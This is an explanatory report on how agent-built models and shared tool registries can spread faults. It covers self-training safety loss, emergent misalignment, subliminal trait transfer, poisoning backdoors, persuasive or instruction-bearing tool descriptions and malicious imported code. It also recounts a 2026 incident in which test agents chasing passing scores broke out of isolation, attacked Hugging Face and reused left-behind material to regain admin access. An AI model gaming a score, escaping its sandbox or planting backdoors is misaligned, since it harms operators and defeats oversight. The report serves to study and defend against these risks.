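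Two other self-trained models became less safe. One, with 70 billion parameters, had learned from planning tasks it generated itself. The other, SEAgent, operates a computer through its screen and had practised on tasks that a second model made steadily harder. Across 140 risky situations, SEAgent's rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. On phishing websites, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, though SEAgent got better at avoiding fake "prove you are human" pages.

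Shao and colleagues inspected the problems and solutions that the smaller coding model generated for itself and found nothing overtly harmful. They then used the correct solutions for plain fine-tuning of the original model, without the trial-and-error rewards. The model's HarmBench safe rate fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% under the original method. The researchers call the comparison preliminary, and it covers only one model. The result is still concerning for pipelines run by agents, because the agents in PostTrainBench relied mainly on plain fine-tuning with example answers.

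Shao and colleagues partly repaired the self-trained Qwen2.5-7B by training it on 1,000 pairs of answers chosen to teach it which of two replies is safer. Its safe rate rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%. Self-training had reduced the number of safe answers to the 400 requests by 18, and the repair recovered 13. This model had lost the least on HarmBench, so the others might be harder to restore. The repair needed outside data and human supervision, which a company may have hoped to avoid by letting an agent do the training.

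### Narrow training on bad examples can spread

A model can still refuse harmful requests after training but become harmful in other ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and gave no warning about it. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, ones that conflict with what its developers and users want, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and illegal advice. The original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to these questions 0% of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after the same kind of training.

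Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. To compare it with a simple loss of refusals, they trained other models to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied but did not show the same broad change. The insecure-code models still refused most explicit harmful requests, so they could pass a safety test made up of such requests.

Models trained on secure code behaved normally, and models trained on the same flawed code apparently did too when the user in the examples had asked for it for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code itself. A model trained to insert flaws into a customer's program may be learning to act as a malicious assistant.

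*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports something like this. A model's internal activity at one layer is a list of numbers h, and a subspace is a small set of directions within it. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, the operation

h − UUᵀh

removes whatever part of h lies in it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers applied this throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, and the answers became more coherent. Adding the same directions to an untrained copy of the model made it misaligned, increasingly so as the dose went up. If this is how the fault usually arises, the harmful behaviour is already available in the original model and narrow training only strengthens it. That would help explain how so few examples can do so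 much.

How common the problem is depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained adapters for eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, making 104 adapters. They tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, leaving out questions from the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate after it, their measure is

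(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. The average ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Adapters trained on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero, which is good evidence that the bad answers caused the change.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and vulnerability among their eight models, although Betley and colleagues had found the effect nearly absent in weaker models. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its score may come from incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B may have scored near zero simply because the adapters had less effect on it, since only 16 of its 64 layers use the attention mechanism they were designed to alter. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

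A clean result on the usual questions is weak evidence about any particular behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies use, but it raised the discrimination score by 0.18. Training on a dataset of bad mathematics also produced no misaligned answers to those questions, but it shifted the deception score by 0.31.

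The same questions can fail to reveal a fault that depends on context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate rose to 25.0% when the model was instructed to format its answer as a Python string, as in a coding task. With 20% insecure code, the rate under the same instruction was 22.3%, and the effect was still present with 5%.

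Further training didn't reliably remove the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. The models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code. They also found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching-purposes data, which had seemed harmless, became misaligned when the test question included similar wording about education.

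An agent that collects bad examples will probably do so by accident, because company records contain them. Suppose the email company wants a model to draft replies, and an agent trains one on 10,000 replies that staff have sent. One employee regularly told customers a false refund deadline. The model might learn only to give the wrong deadline, or it might become more deceptive in general. The experiments make the second outcome plausible but don't show how likely it is, because most of them used data that researchers had made bad on purpose. Betley and colleagues mention a study that used mistakes people had naturally made. Broad misalignment appeared there too, but along with incoherent answers, which a company would be more likely to notice.

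### A student model can pick up traits from unrelated data

Another problem with distillation is that data that looks harmless can still change the student model's behaviour. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as subliminal learning. In the version described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". The teacher's answers don't mention cats, but a student fine-tuned on them sometimes starts to name the cat as its favourite animal.

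Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version takes a teacher that differs from the student by a small change in weights, d. Let J be the matrix that describes how much each output changes when each weight changes a little. On any given input, the two models' outputs differ by about Jd. Training the student to imitate the teacher moves its weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that movement and d is

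d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

which can't be negative. A small training step therefore moves the student towards the teacher as a whole, or at worst sideways, and this holds whether the input is about cats or numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the argument no longer works.

Experiments mostly show that a shared starting point matters, though the condition is less strict than the theory suggests. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B wrote a million number sequences while instructed to love cats. A student made from the same model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers after training on them. A Llama student trained on the same numbers did so in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models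 in either direction.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) distinguished two senses of "the same model". They used several published versions of small models with 160 million weights. Some versions shared their initial random weights, and some were trained on the same text in the same order. The table shows the number of runs in which the student's preference for the animal ended up higher than in every comparison run, and the typical rise in those runs.

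| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every comparison run | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between different models is therefore real but usually weak. Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all the weights without an adapter, which is evidence against the claim that low-rank adapters cause the effect. To investigate what carries the signal, they generated new sequences by drawing numbers at random, preserving only how often the teacher had used each number. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in the small models. In larger OLMo models they produced 5% to 36%, so the transfer there also depended on something subtler than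 number frequency.

The method can also transmit worse traits than a fondness for cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student that learned only from the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with those names and on none with male names. In another test, the teacher cheated at computer chess by methods such as overwriting the board. Its student cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. In both cases, the student and teacher shared a base model, and the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). These probabilities carry much more information than the finished text.

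This should worry a company more when the teacher and student start from the same weights. EvoDS used DeepSeek-V3.1 to teach a Qwen model, so the concern is weaker there. It would be stronger if the email sorter's accuracy dropped and an agent trained a replacement from the same open-weight base, using the old sorter's answers as labels for new emails. The strength of the effect in that case is unknown, because none of these experiments used a teacher that could only return one of five labels. Removing suspicious words from the data would give little protection, because the effect appeared in the experiments even after such words had been removed.

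### Private data can end up in the weights

Training a language model to produce text means raising the probability it gives to each next token in the training data. The model can learn to predict most of a customer's email, such as the greeting or the complaint about a late parcel, from general patterns. Before training, it gives each digit of the customer's account number a probability of about one in ten, and it can improve on that only by memorizing the number. If an agent trains the model on the same data several times, the model has several chances to memorize it.

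The email adapter's size alone doesn't rule out that it has memorised a good part of its training data. The adapter takes up about 50 megabytes, while the 10,000 training emails total roughly 10 megabytes if each has about 1,000 characters (again, illustrative numbers). However, an adapter can't use its space as efficiently as a text file.

How much private text a model memorizes depends heavily on what the agent trains it to predict. Domingues and colleagues, for example, calculated the loss only on the answers, not the prompts. An email sorter trained this way has to predict one of five folder names, so memorizing an account number from the body of an email would do little to reduce its loss. If the agent includes the whole record in the loss, the model is also trained to reproduce the private text. This choice is one setting in a training script, and the sorter might score just as well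 either way. A model that drafts replies is riskier because it learns to write text like the staff's replies, which often repeat names, addresses and order numbers.

Irregular demonstrated that information can leak from retrained weights in a system run by agents, but the demonstration doesn't give a leak rate that a company could apply to its own data.

### Poisoned data can plant a backdoor

The faults described so far don't require an attacker, but someone can also deliberately give a model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. One way to do this is to poison the training data by adding examples that link the trigger to the behaviour. The model learns this link as it would any other pattern. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that deliberately planted backdoors could persist through later safety training.

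Planted training examples can bear little resemblance to the harm they eventually cause, as an experiment in Dubiński and colleagues' work on conditional misalignment shows. They trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. With 20% fish recipes in the mixture, they found no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and the model was as accurate as before on a standard test of truthfulness. But when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none when the same remark was about a road trip. Fishing had become a trigger without anyone choosing it as one, because the model had picked up the feature that separated the bad examples from the good ones.

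The email company is exposed to this because anyone can send it an email. Suppose an attacker sends 100 messages that plainly ask for refunds, each ending with the same odd phrase. Staff correctly file them under "refund", and the agent later includes them in its training data. The sorter may learn to label any message containing the phrase as "refund", which would let the attacker get any message into that queue by adding the phrase.

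The test would not reveal this. About one-sixth of the company's 12,000 filed emails go into the test set, including around 17 of the attacker's messages. The sorter files these correctly, so its score goes up slightly. It is unclear whether 100 messages would be enough. The fish experiment used far higher proportions, between 10% and 30%, and the result would depend on the phrase and the training settings.

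Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, argue that self-training also makes attacks last longer. A malicious instruction hidden in a document normally affects an agent for one session, but if the agent trains on a saved record of what it did, the effect can enter the weights and remain after the document is gone. They say weight changes cannot be rolled back precisely. That seems too strong for an adapter, since a company that kept the base model can remove the adapter and recover the original exactly. But the company first has to find out which adapter is at fault, and by then other models may have learned from the adapter's outputs.

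### A label can do less harm than text

Most of these experiments tested models that generate free-form text, but many registered tools do much less. A small model trained from scratch to predict delivery times has no refusal behavior that training could weaken and no malicious persona that it could bring out. The email sorter can't pass dangerous code or a persuasive lie to another agent, because its wrapper allows only the folder names through.

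The restriction also limits how much each call can leak. A classifier with ten possible labels returns at most log₂10, or about 3.3, bits per call. A random 16-digit card number holds about 53 bits, so even a model built to leak one would need at least 16 calls. More realistically, someone who can see the sorter's confidence might notice that it is unusually high for a certain email and guess that the email was in the training data.

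Weakened refusals matter little while the wrapper is in place, since nobody asks the sorter to write malware and it couldn't return any. But the wrapper restricts only one route to the model and doesn't change the weights, so the problem returns if someone merges the adapter into a model that other agents run on, or loads it without the wrapper to draft replies.

Emergent misalignment and subliminal traits are harder to assess in a classifier. Domingues and colleagues found shifts in discrimination, and a similar tendency could affect labels, for instance if the sorter labelled complaints written in poor English "other" more often. The experiments described here didn't test models that can only return a label, so they don't show whether this happens or how large the effect would be.

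Restricting the model's output to valid labels does not weaken a backdoor. An attacker who wants an email in the refund queue only needs the model to output "refund", which the wrapper accepts as valid. The harm depends on what the other agents do with the label. The attacker gains very little if a person reads every refund request, but can get money if an agent pays small refunds automatically.

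### How 97% accuracy can hide a broken folder

The restriction does not prevent ordinary errors either, and these can occur without an attacker or a strange effect of training. If the agent improves the email sorter until it gets 97% of the 2,000 held-back emails right, it still makes 60 mistakes. The illustrative numbers below show one way those mistakes could be distributed.

| Correct folder | Emails in the test | Sorted correctly | Accuracy |
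|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 760 | 752 | 98.9% |
| Delivery | 640 | 633 | 98.9% |
| Refund | 360 | 355 | 98.6% |
| Other | 200 | 196 | 98.0% |
| Complaint | 40 | 4 | 10.0% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,940 | 97.0% |

The sorter misfiles nine out of ten complaints. Overall accuracy is the average of the folder accuracies, weighted by each folder's share of the emails. Complaints make up 2% of the emails, so misfiling all of them would lower overall accuracy by only two points. The unweighted average of the five folder accuracies is 80.9%, which is a much better warning sign.

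Training encourages this result for the same reason. If the training set has the same proportions, only 200 of its 10,000 emails are complaints, and they contribute little to the average loss unless the sorter does very badly on them. An agent can correct for this by giving rare examples more weight. In one case, EvoDS wrote itself a tool for unbalanced data. But an agent whose instructions mention only overall accuracy has little reason to make such a correction.

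The consequences depend on which folders the misfiled complaints end up in. If the 36 complaints were scattered across four folders, staff in each would occasionally see a message that didn't belong and might report it. If they all go to "other", where an agent sends a polite standard reply, the complaints team sees only that few complaints came in that week. At 5,000 emails a day, the company would receive about 100 complaints and misfile 90 of them. All 200 agents that call the sorter would get the same wrong answer, so comparing their results would not expose the mistake.

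Checking each folder separately would catch this case, because 36 errors out of 40 are hard to miss. It works less well for rarer kinds of email. Suppose only four of the 2,000 test emails are legal threats, which belong under "complaint", and the sorter misfiles a quarter of legal threats in general. It would still have about a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of filing all four correctly. A perfect score on those four emails would therefore be little evidence that the sorter handles legal threats well, and the company would need to collect more examples before it could trust the sorter with them.

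## How does a faulty or malicious tool spread through a shared registry?

An email sorter that misfiles nine complaints in ten does harm only once other agents call it. They decide whether to call it based on a few lines of text that the tool's maker wrote.

### How an agent finds a tool

The simplest way to tell an agent which tools exist is to put every tool's description into its input, but the descriptions soon take up too much room. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an Anthropic example in which 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens before the agent had read any requests. With larger registries, agents usually search. The agent in *TheMCPCompany* (2025) has one function that takes a text query and returns matching tools, and another that calls the one it picks. It can search again at every step, which helps because a task often shares few words with the tools it needs. For example,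 backing up a cloud storage account may require a tool for assigning roles, which a search for "backup" would probably miss.

The search software ranks the tools and passes only the top few to the agent. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reports that in a collection of 3,251 tools, a shortlist of five contained the right one 64.7% of the time. A longer list would contain it more often but would make the choice harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool in 87.1% of cases when the list always had five tools, and in 93.1% when the software varied the length and usually kept it shorter.

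Agents find and choose a tool without looking at how it works. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, examined the entries of 367,174 MCP tools. Of these, 169 were called `send_email`, with 78 different sets of inputs among them. The researchers then gave five language models ordinary requests and a choice of near-identical tools, changing one part of the entry at a time.

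When two email tools differed only in the name of one input, models chose the tool that used `recipient_id` instead of `to` between 1% and 10% of the time, depending on the model. When the name was `receiver` instead, they chose that tool between 35% and 51% of the time. The models probably took `recipient_id` to mean an account identifier, which the user hadn't given.

To separate such effects from the order of the list, Li and colleagues modelled the probability of choosing tool *i* as

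exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the more common form of the part under test (for descriptions, the fuller form) and 0 otherwise, and γᵢ is the advantage of its place in the list. For changes to the inputs, the median size of β was 3.82, which means odds of e^3.82, or about 46 to 1, between two tools in equally good positions. For changes to the server's name, the median was 1.48, which means odds of about 4 to 1.

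The models chose according to the task when only one tool could do it. For example, when a request named a second person to copy in, all five chose the only tool that could do that. Wording matters most when several tools look equally suitable, which will happen often in a registry if agents keep adding their own versions of the same tool.

According to *From Language to Action* (2026), people and agents often find MCP servers by manual search or from what they already know, which favours well-known servers. A faulty server that becomes popular early can therefore keep attracting users because it is well known, regardless of its quality.

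### Descriptions as advertising

A tool's maker usually wants others to use it, and the description is the obvious place to persuade them. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models pairs of tools and added uncheckable praise to one description in each pair, such as "world-class" or a claim that the tool was popular among developers. Combining four kinds of praise raised the praised tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. A checkable specification raised that share by about as much as a single superlative did.

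Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, such as a 5 MB maximum for a 300 MB file, GPT-5.4-nano chose it 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much it was praised. The models seem to have checked categories more reliably than numbers.

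Listing order had an even larger effect. When two tools had identical descriptions, both models favoured the first one listed, with a gap of 72 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Wang tested in an earlier exploratory study, preferred the second. In that study, a general warning that some tools were commercial partners changed the behaviour of only one model in five. Presenting the limits as separate fields and removing the sales text worked better, raising GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%.

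These experiments mostly offered two tools at a time, and the preregistered ones covered only two small models. Still, Wang's advice is easy to follow. Wang recommends that registries show each tool's limits as fields, keep promotional text away from agents and shuffle the order of tools.

The agent that trained the email sorter also writes its registry description. "Accurately sorts customer emails" would be a fair description of a model with a 97% test score, but readers wouldn't learn from it that the complaints folder is broken. A field for accuracy on each folder would reveal the problem if someone had measured it. An agent rewarded for how often others call its tools would also have a reason to learn which phrases attract calls.

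Besides advertising the tool, a malicious description can contain instructions, because it becomes part of the calling agent's input. The agent's model may follow these instructions without ever calling the tool.

### Sound tools in the wrong place

A tool that is safe for its original task can cause harm when it is reused for another. In one of Shao and colleagues' misevolution experiments, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal information from customer data, using a fixed list of items such as names and phone numbers. When the agent later used it on medical records, the tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

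They tested this more systematically with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive into a folder. The second looked similar but carried a security risk. For example, the new archive might contain a file whose path points outside the folder, so unpacking it could overwrite a file elsewhere on the computer. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, judged whether the agent handled the second task safely.

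Across eight models, the outcome was unsafe in an average of 65.5% of cases. GPT-4o had the highest rate, 76% (19 of 25 cases). The paper's introduction gives "over 76%" as the rate for agents built on leading models, but that figure is GPT-4o's alone. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the lowest rate, 56%, but it also judged the outcomes, and the next two models each had only one more unsafe case.

The average combines two kinds of failure that were about equally common. In 34.5% of cases, the tool itself was flawed. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, typically by leaving out a check that the new task needed. Inspecting tools before they enter a registry could at best prevent the first kind of failure, because the second depends on a task that nobody had seen when the tool was made.

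### Code that agents take from strangers

Agents also import tools that other people have written. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in eight popular projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. They gave each project's text to an agent and asked it to wrap the project as an MCP tool. The six models they tested refused between 0.27% and 7.28% of the samples. GPT-4o and Llama3.1-70B had the lowest rate, each refusing one sample out of 371.

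Instructing the agents to assess the project's safety first, and to refuse if it seemed unsafe, raised the refusal rate to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and 68.5% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The agents could evidently recognise much of the malicious code once they had a reason to look for it, but they still let nearly a third of the samples through. An agent could also reach a high refusal rate by rejecting good projects, so these figures are more informative alongside the refusal rate for clean projects.

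The tests used models from 2024 and 2025. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated both tests with 11 newer models. In their version, the agent searched its stored tools and received the three whose descriptions best matched the task. Unsafe reuse ranged from 24% to 56%, with an average of 43%. That is lower than before, but differences in set-up may explain part of the fall. The agents adopted between 82% and 95% of the malicious projects. The researchers then added a reminder that tools and downloaded code might be unsafe. Its effect varied widely between models, as a selection of them shows.

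| Model | Unsafe tool reuse, before → after reminder | Malicious projects adopted, before → after reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24% → 20% | 83.7% → 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% → 40% | 86.2% → 3.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 56% → 16% | 95.0% → 2.7% |
| Grok-4 | 48% → 32% | 94.4% → 70.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40% → 52% | 88.2% → 86.8% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 52% → 44% | 89.0% → 89.2% |

Each model had 25 cases, so Kimi-K2's rise in unsafe reuse is only three cases. In the last column, the drops for the first four models are much too large to be chance. Adding one reminder nearly solved the problem of malicious projects for Claude and Gemini but had almost no effect for Kimi-K2 and Seed-OSS. Claude's unsafe reuse didn't change, which makes sense if that danger depends more on how well a tool fits a new task than on visible flaws in the code.

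A shared registry makes even a low import rate less protective, because one import can be enough to spread a harmful tool. Suppose 200 agents each find a malicious project and have an independent 3% chance of importing it. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Agents that run on the same model would tend to make the same decision, so the true chance that all refuse is probably higher. But once one agent imports and lists the tool, the others see an internal entry with a reassuring description.

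Tools that agents write themselves have a similar problem, since they arrive with no record of outside review. Lin and colleagues add that a dangerous tool tends to stay in the library if it proves useful. They planted 40 attacks in Hermes, an open-source framework for agents that modify themselves, and report that all 40 persisted and that its security scanner blocked one. These figures seem inconsistent, because a blocked attack should not persist, but either way the scanner stopped at most one of the 40.

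Both sets of misevolution experiments used code tools, so they didn't test how agents would treat a trained model with a hidden fault. Agents may well do worse with a model, because the reminder presumably worked by making them read the code more suspiciously, and they can't learn much by reading a file of 26 million numbers.

### Old names, model files and borrowed access

A tool can also become faulty or malicious after agents start relying on it, because some registries, such as Hazy Research's, let a new entry replace an old one under the same name. The replacement may come from an attacker, or from a colleague's agent whose newly trained sorter is slightly better overall but fails for one of the folders. Other registries let callers keep using one exact version, but those callers also miss fixes. Signatures and lineage records help show what changed and who changed it.

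Loading a model file can itself run malicious code. Some older formats rely on pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and an attacker can add instructions that run any program on the computer that loads it. Because this code runs when the file is loaded, testing the model's answers comes too late to prevent the attack. Newer formats such as safetensors prevent it by storing only the model's weights and a description of their layout, but the weights can still contain a backdoor.

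The damage such code can do depends on where it runs. If the sorter runs on its own server, it receives the text of an email and little else. If its wrapper runs on the calling agent's computer, under the agent's account, it may read whatever the agent can, including saved passwords and customer records. With 200 callers, it could combine the access of them all, even though its task needs none of it. Rules about who may publish a tool matter more when tools run on the caller's computer.

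A case from May 2026 combined several of these weaknesses. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) describes a project on Hugging Face, a public hub for models and datasets, that posed as OpenAI's work. The project was named "OpenAI Privacy Filter" and supposedly removed private information from training data. It reached first place on the hub's trending list before it was removed. People who ran its loader script installed a program that stole their saved credentials.

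CipherWatch estimates that 244,000 users ran the script. This estimate is uncertain because a hub can count downloads but can't track what people do with the files afterwards. The security firm Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), apparently describing the same campaign, reports that researchers at HiddenLayer found links to malicious packages on npm, a registry of JavaScript code. Nobody has confirmed who was behind the campaign.

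The malware was in the loader script, so a careful reader could in principle have found it. The model was there to lure users, and its famous name and high ranking persuaded them. Praise and position had a similar effect in Wang's experiments.

### When a tool's answers train the next model

Faults can also spread through a tool's outputs. Suppose an agent is replacing the email sorter and needs labels for 12,000 new emails. Staff would take weeks to label them, so the agent uses the old sorter instead. As in the earlier example, 2% of the emails are complaints, and the sorter misfiles nine in ten of them. Of the 200 complaints among the 10,000 emails used for training, 180 get the wrong label.

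The test makes this worse, because its 2,000 emails also carry the old sorter's labels, about 60 of them wrong. A perfect new sorter would disagree with those 60 and score 97%, while an exact copy of the old sorter would score 100%. An agent that picks the higher score would choose the faulty copy over the correct sorter, and the test report would support that choice. Testing on a few hundred emails labelled by staff, including enough complaints, would avoid this.

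Small amounts of bad data may have wider effects on models that write text. Liu and colleagues found that when 1% to 5% of the training data was misaligned answers, models became dishonest on unrelated subjects too. This matters more for a model that drafts replies than for the sorter, especially if the drafting model is trained on other agents' drafts.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents exploit software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the agents' full ability. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

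The agents were supposed to work in isolation but had access to a shared store of software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the store to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

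OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. But METR concluded, based on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that people host there), and it found its published packages clean. According to a later timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to the test.

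According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They changed one private repository, but the change never reached a release. They also used accounts on four other services. Neither company reports any change to a publicly downloadable model.

An incident in OpenAI's own package store was closer to a poisoned registry. One agent got the store to keep content the agent had chosen under the name of a trusted software image. Any test machine that then requested the trusted image could have received and run the substitute, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

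Material that agents left in the store also outlasted them. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July after an outage, removed the agents' access and restarted the tests two days later. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material from the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. Before the clean-up, many jobs had shared one credential for the store, which makes it harder to tell which agent did what.

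The incident is little evidence of how likely such an attack would be at an email company, whose agents would have weaker hacking skills and no instruction to break into anything. But the store was ordinary infrastructure. A registry that many agents can write to and all of them trust can be used in the same way to pass messages and spread tampered software, whether or not its owner planned for either.

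### Five days in the registry

Suppose the email company's 200 agents each do 50 tasks a day and call the sorter in 2% of them. That makes 200 × 50 × 0.02 = 200 calls a day, which assumes lighter use than if every email went through the tool. If somebody withdraws the sorter at the end of the fifth day, it will have handled 1,000 calls.

At 97% accuracy, about 30 of those answers are wrong. Each agent has made only five calls, and the chance that all five were right is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. Most agents have therefore received no wrong answers, and very few have received enough to suggest a pattern. To find a pattern, somebody would have to collect the errors from all the agents in one place.

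How long the fault lasts depends on how often people notice it. If a share *e* of the answers is wrong, and someone reports a wrong answer with probability *q*, the expected number of calls up to the first report is

1 / (e × q)

With e = 0.03 and q = 1/30, the first report is expected after 1,000 calls, or five days. The expected number of wrong answers by then is 1/q, or 30, however popular the tool is. Heavier use brings the first report sooner, but after that it only adds to the damage, because users make more calls during each hour of delay.

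The calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally noticeable, which is optimistic. Someone will probably report a refund request that ends up in the delivery folder, but a complaint that gets a polite standard reply may never be noticed. As *q* approaches zero, the expected number of wrong answers grows without limit.

Withdrawing the sorter stops new calls but leaves its earlier answers in place. Agents have already sent replies and perhaps paid refunds based on them. If the company logged the calls, it can find all 1,000 answers, but the log won't show what other agents later made from them. One agent may have trained its own model on the first 600 labels, and that model would still be in the registry under a different name.

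## How far can self-built tools raise an agent's capability, and could that end in catastrophe?

Once somebody has repaired the complaints folder, the email sorter makes the company's agents better at one job but not at training models, so the next model is just as hard to build. If an agent then trains a model that finds misfiled emails in training data, every model the agents train afterwards can start from cleaner data, including models for jobs nobody has thought of yet.

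The email sorter is a task tool, meaning that it improves performance at some task. The data cleaner is a toolmaking tool because it improves how other tools are made. The benefits of a hundred task tools add up, but having ninety-nine of them doesn't make the last one easier to build. Only the gains from toolmaking tools can compound, because each gain can make the next one larger or easier to achieve.

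The distinction is unclear in some cases. A cheap sorter saves money that the company can spend on training. For a coding agent, writing programs is both its daily work and the way it would improve itself.

### When compounding has a limit

Suppose the first round of tool-building raises an agent's ability by g, and each later round adds r times as much as the round before. After n rounds the total gain is

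g + gr + gr² + … + grⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches g / (1 − r). With g = 10 points and r = 0.5, the rounds add 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. The total reaches 18.75 after four rounds and never passes 20. If r is exactly 1, the formula doesn't apply, but every round adds another 10 points, so the total grows without limit. If r is above 1, each round adds more than the last. A pure task tool contributes only g.

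The total is very sensitive to r when r is close to 1. It is 50 points at r = 0.8, 100 at 0.9 and 200 at 0.95. Two rounds of data can't show whether the total has a limit. If a team measures a gain of 10 points and then one of 8, each uncertain by 3 points either way, r could be as low as 5/13 (0.38), and the loop would already have produced most of its total gain. But r could also be as high as 11/7 (1.57), and the total would then have no limit.

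A test score cannot exceed 100%, so on any fixed test r must eventually fall below 1, even if the agent's ability is still rising. r describes how far a loop goes, but its speed also depends on how long each round takes. A loop with r = 0.9 and a round every day would gain nearly all of its 100 points within a month. A loop with r = 1.1 and one round a year has no limit, but people would have much longer to react.

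### What pushes r up or down

Useful gaps run out. The company's agents need the sorter in 2% of their tasks, so even a perfect one leaves the other 98% unchanged, and an agent that picks its projects sensibly fills the most valuable gaps first. The same limit applies to toolmaking. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times faster. An agent that spends half its time writing code and half waiting for training runs would work 1.8 times as fast if it wrote code ten times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its pace.

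To go further, the agent has to shorten training time, and AI helps with that too. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A faster fine-tuning script shortens every later training run, so it also speeds up the making of new tools. But people took part throughout, and the pilot measured only one round of improvement.

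Data collection is harder to speed up. The company has 12,000 filed emails, and customers don't write more when the agent gets better at training models. The agent can label new emails with an existing model, but a model trained on those labels may copy the existing model's mistakes.

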